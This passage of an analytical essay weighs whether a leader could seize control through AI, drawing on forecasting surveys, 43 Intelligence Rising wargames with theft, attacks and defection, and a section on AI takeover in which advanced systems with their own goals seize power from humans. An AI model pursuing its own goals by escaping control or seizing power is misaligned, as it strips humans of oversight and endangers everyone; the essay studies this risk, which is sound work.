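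Question wording has also caused trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* after criticism of how it had presented a question about what other panellists would later judge to be true. Forecasts of "control" would be even easier to misread, because one person might think that an American president with a decisive advantage already controlled the world, while another might first want to know whether Congress could still remove that president.

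Nobody has a track record of forecasting whether one actor will win control, because it will probably happen once or not at all. If it did happen, the result would favour a forecaster who had said 80 per cent over one who had said 40 per cent by only a factor of two, which is weak evidence of skill. The published estimates are useful mainly for their reasoning, and none of them would justify a leader in feeling sure of either escaping punishment or facing it.

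### Forty-three games

Unlike surveys, wargames can show how people respond to a leader. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each team could keep some of its actions secret.

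In the wargames, more than one team often reached the most advanced level of AI on the final turn, so the usual pattern was "winners take all" rather than a single winner. Sometimes a team gained a decisive advantage earlier, typically through cyber power, but this was "not frequent". Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count how many games ended with one actor in control.

Rivals usually resisted defeat. Players stole AI models or research secrets in many games, and in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The organisers came to believe that a good outcome often required an earlier agreement guaranteeing each state's independence, because the losing side would otherwise see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

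In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the organiser asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Much of the betrayal came in the closing minutes, as the theory of last rounds predicts. But this timing may be an artefact of the format, because the game was about to end and nobody could punish a defector afterwards, however many rivals survived in the story.

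The rules may also have favoured shared outcomes. Organisers sometimes introduced a breakthrough as an independent public discovery, which let several teams use it at once. They had also designed the game, and they used dice to help decide the results of many actions. Their findings are based on three organisers' recollections, supported by written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. The games are fairly good evidence that a leader should expect theft and attack, but poor evidence of how often a leader would win. Payne's 2026 contests between language models don't show how often a leader would win either, since they were about nuclear crises, not a lead in AI.

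### When the leader loses control too

A bid for power could also fail because the AI itself takes control, a danger that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned about for years. Advanced AI systems might have goals of their own and seize power to pursue them. An AI takeover would defeat every human bid for power, including the leader's. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might use superintelligence to place itself above all others and then lose that position to the AI.

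The danger is greatest for a leader whose plan depends on overwhelming AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Anyone who owns a system that can disarm a nuclear power has to worry about what it could do to them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that aiming for one specific military capability might be much safer than building superintelligence and asking it for weapons. A leader who took this approach would have less to fear from the AI and perhaps less reason to hold back.

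How much this should restrain a selfish leader depends on the odds. On the forum essay's figures, and assuming a catastrophe leaves the leader with nothing, sharing power is worth 3/4 × 3, or 2.25 a round, to a very patient leader, while a bid for dominance is worth a quarter of the value of control. The bid is the better choice only if control is worth more than 9, three times a fair share. If the bid carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and sharing carried none, control would only have to be worth more than about 3.3.

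LEAP's experts are far less worried than the essay's author. If AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is a 5 per cent chance by 2050, and 10 per cent by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 58 per cent, because they include disasters that people cause with AI but leave out a takeover that disempowers everyone without killing many people.

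Fear of an AI takeover also works differently from fear of punishment. It gives leaders a reason not to build or rely on AI that might escape control, whether or not they mean to share power. But a leader whose AI reliably obeys could break every promise without risking a takeover. Better methods of controlling AI would therefore protect the public from an AI takeover while removing a reason for leaders to be cautious about seizing power.

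People disagree about whether shared power makes a takeover more or less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. One superintelligence would probably be hostile, but a hundred would include about ten allies. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, each team that deployed the most advanced AI rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If each of three systems had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 51 per cent of the time. The risk depends largely on whether the safe systems could contain an unsafe one before it did irreparable harm.

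The players in those games talked a great deal about safety, but no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent danger, although the organisers offered that choice in almost every game. A real leader would have far more to lose than a player in a game, but might also believe that a rival was about to deploy first.
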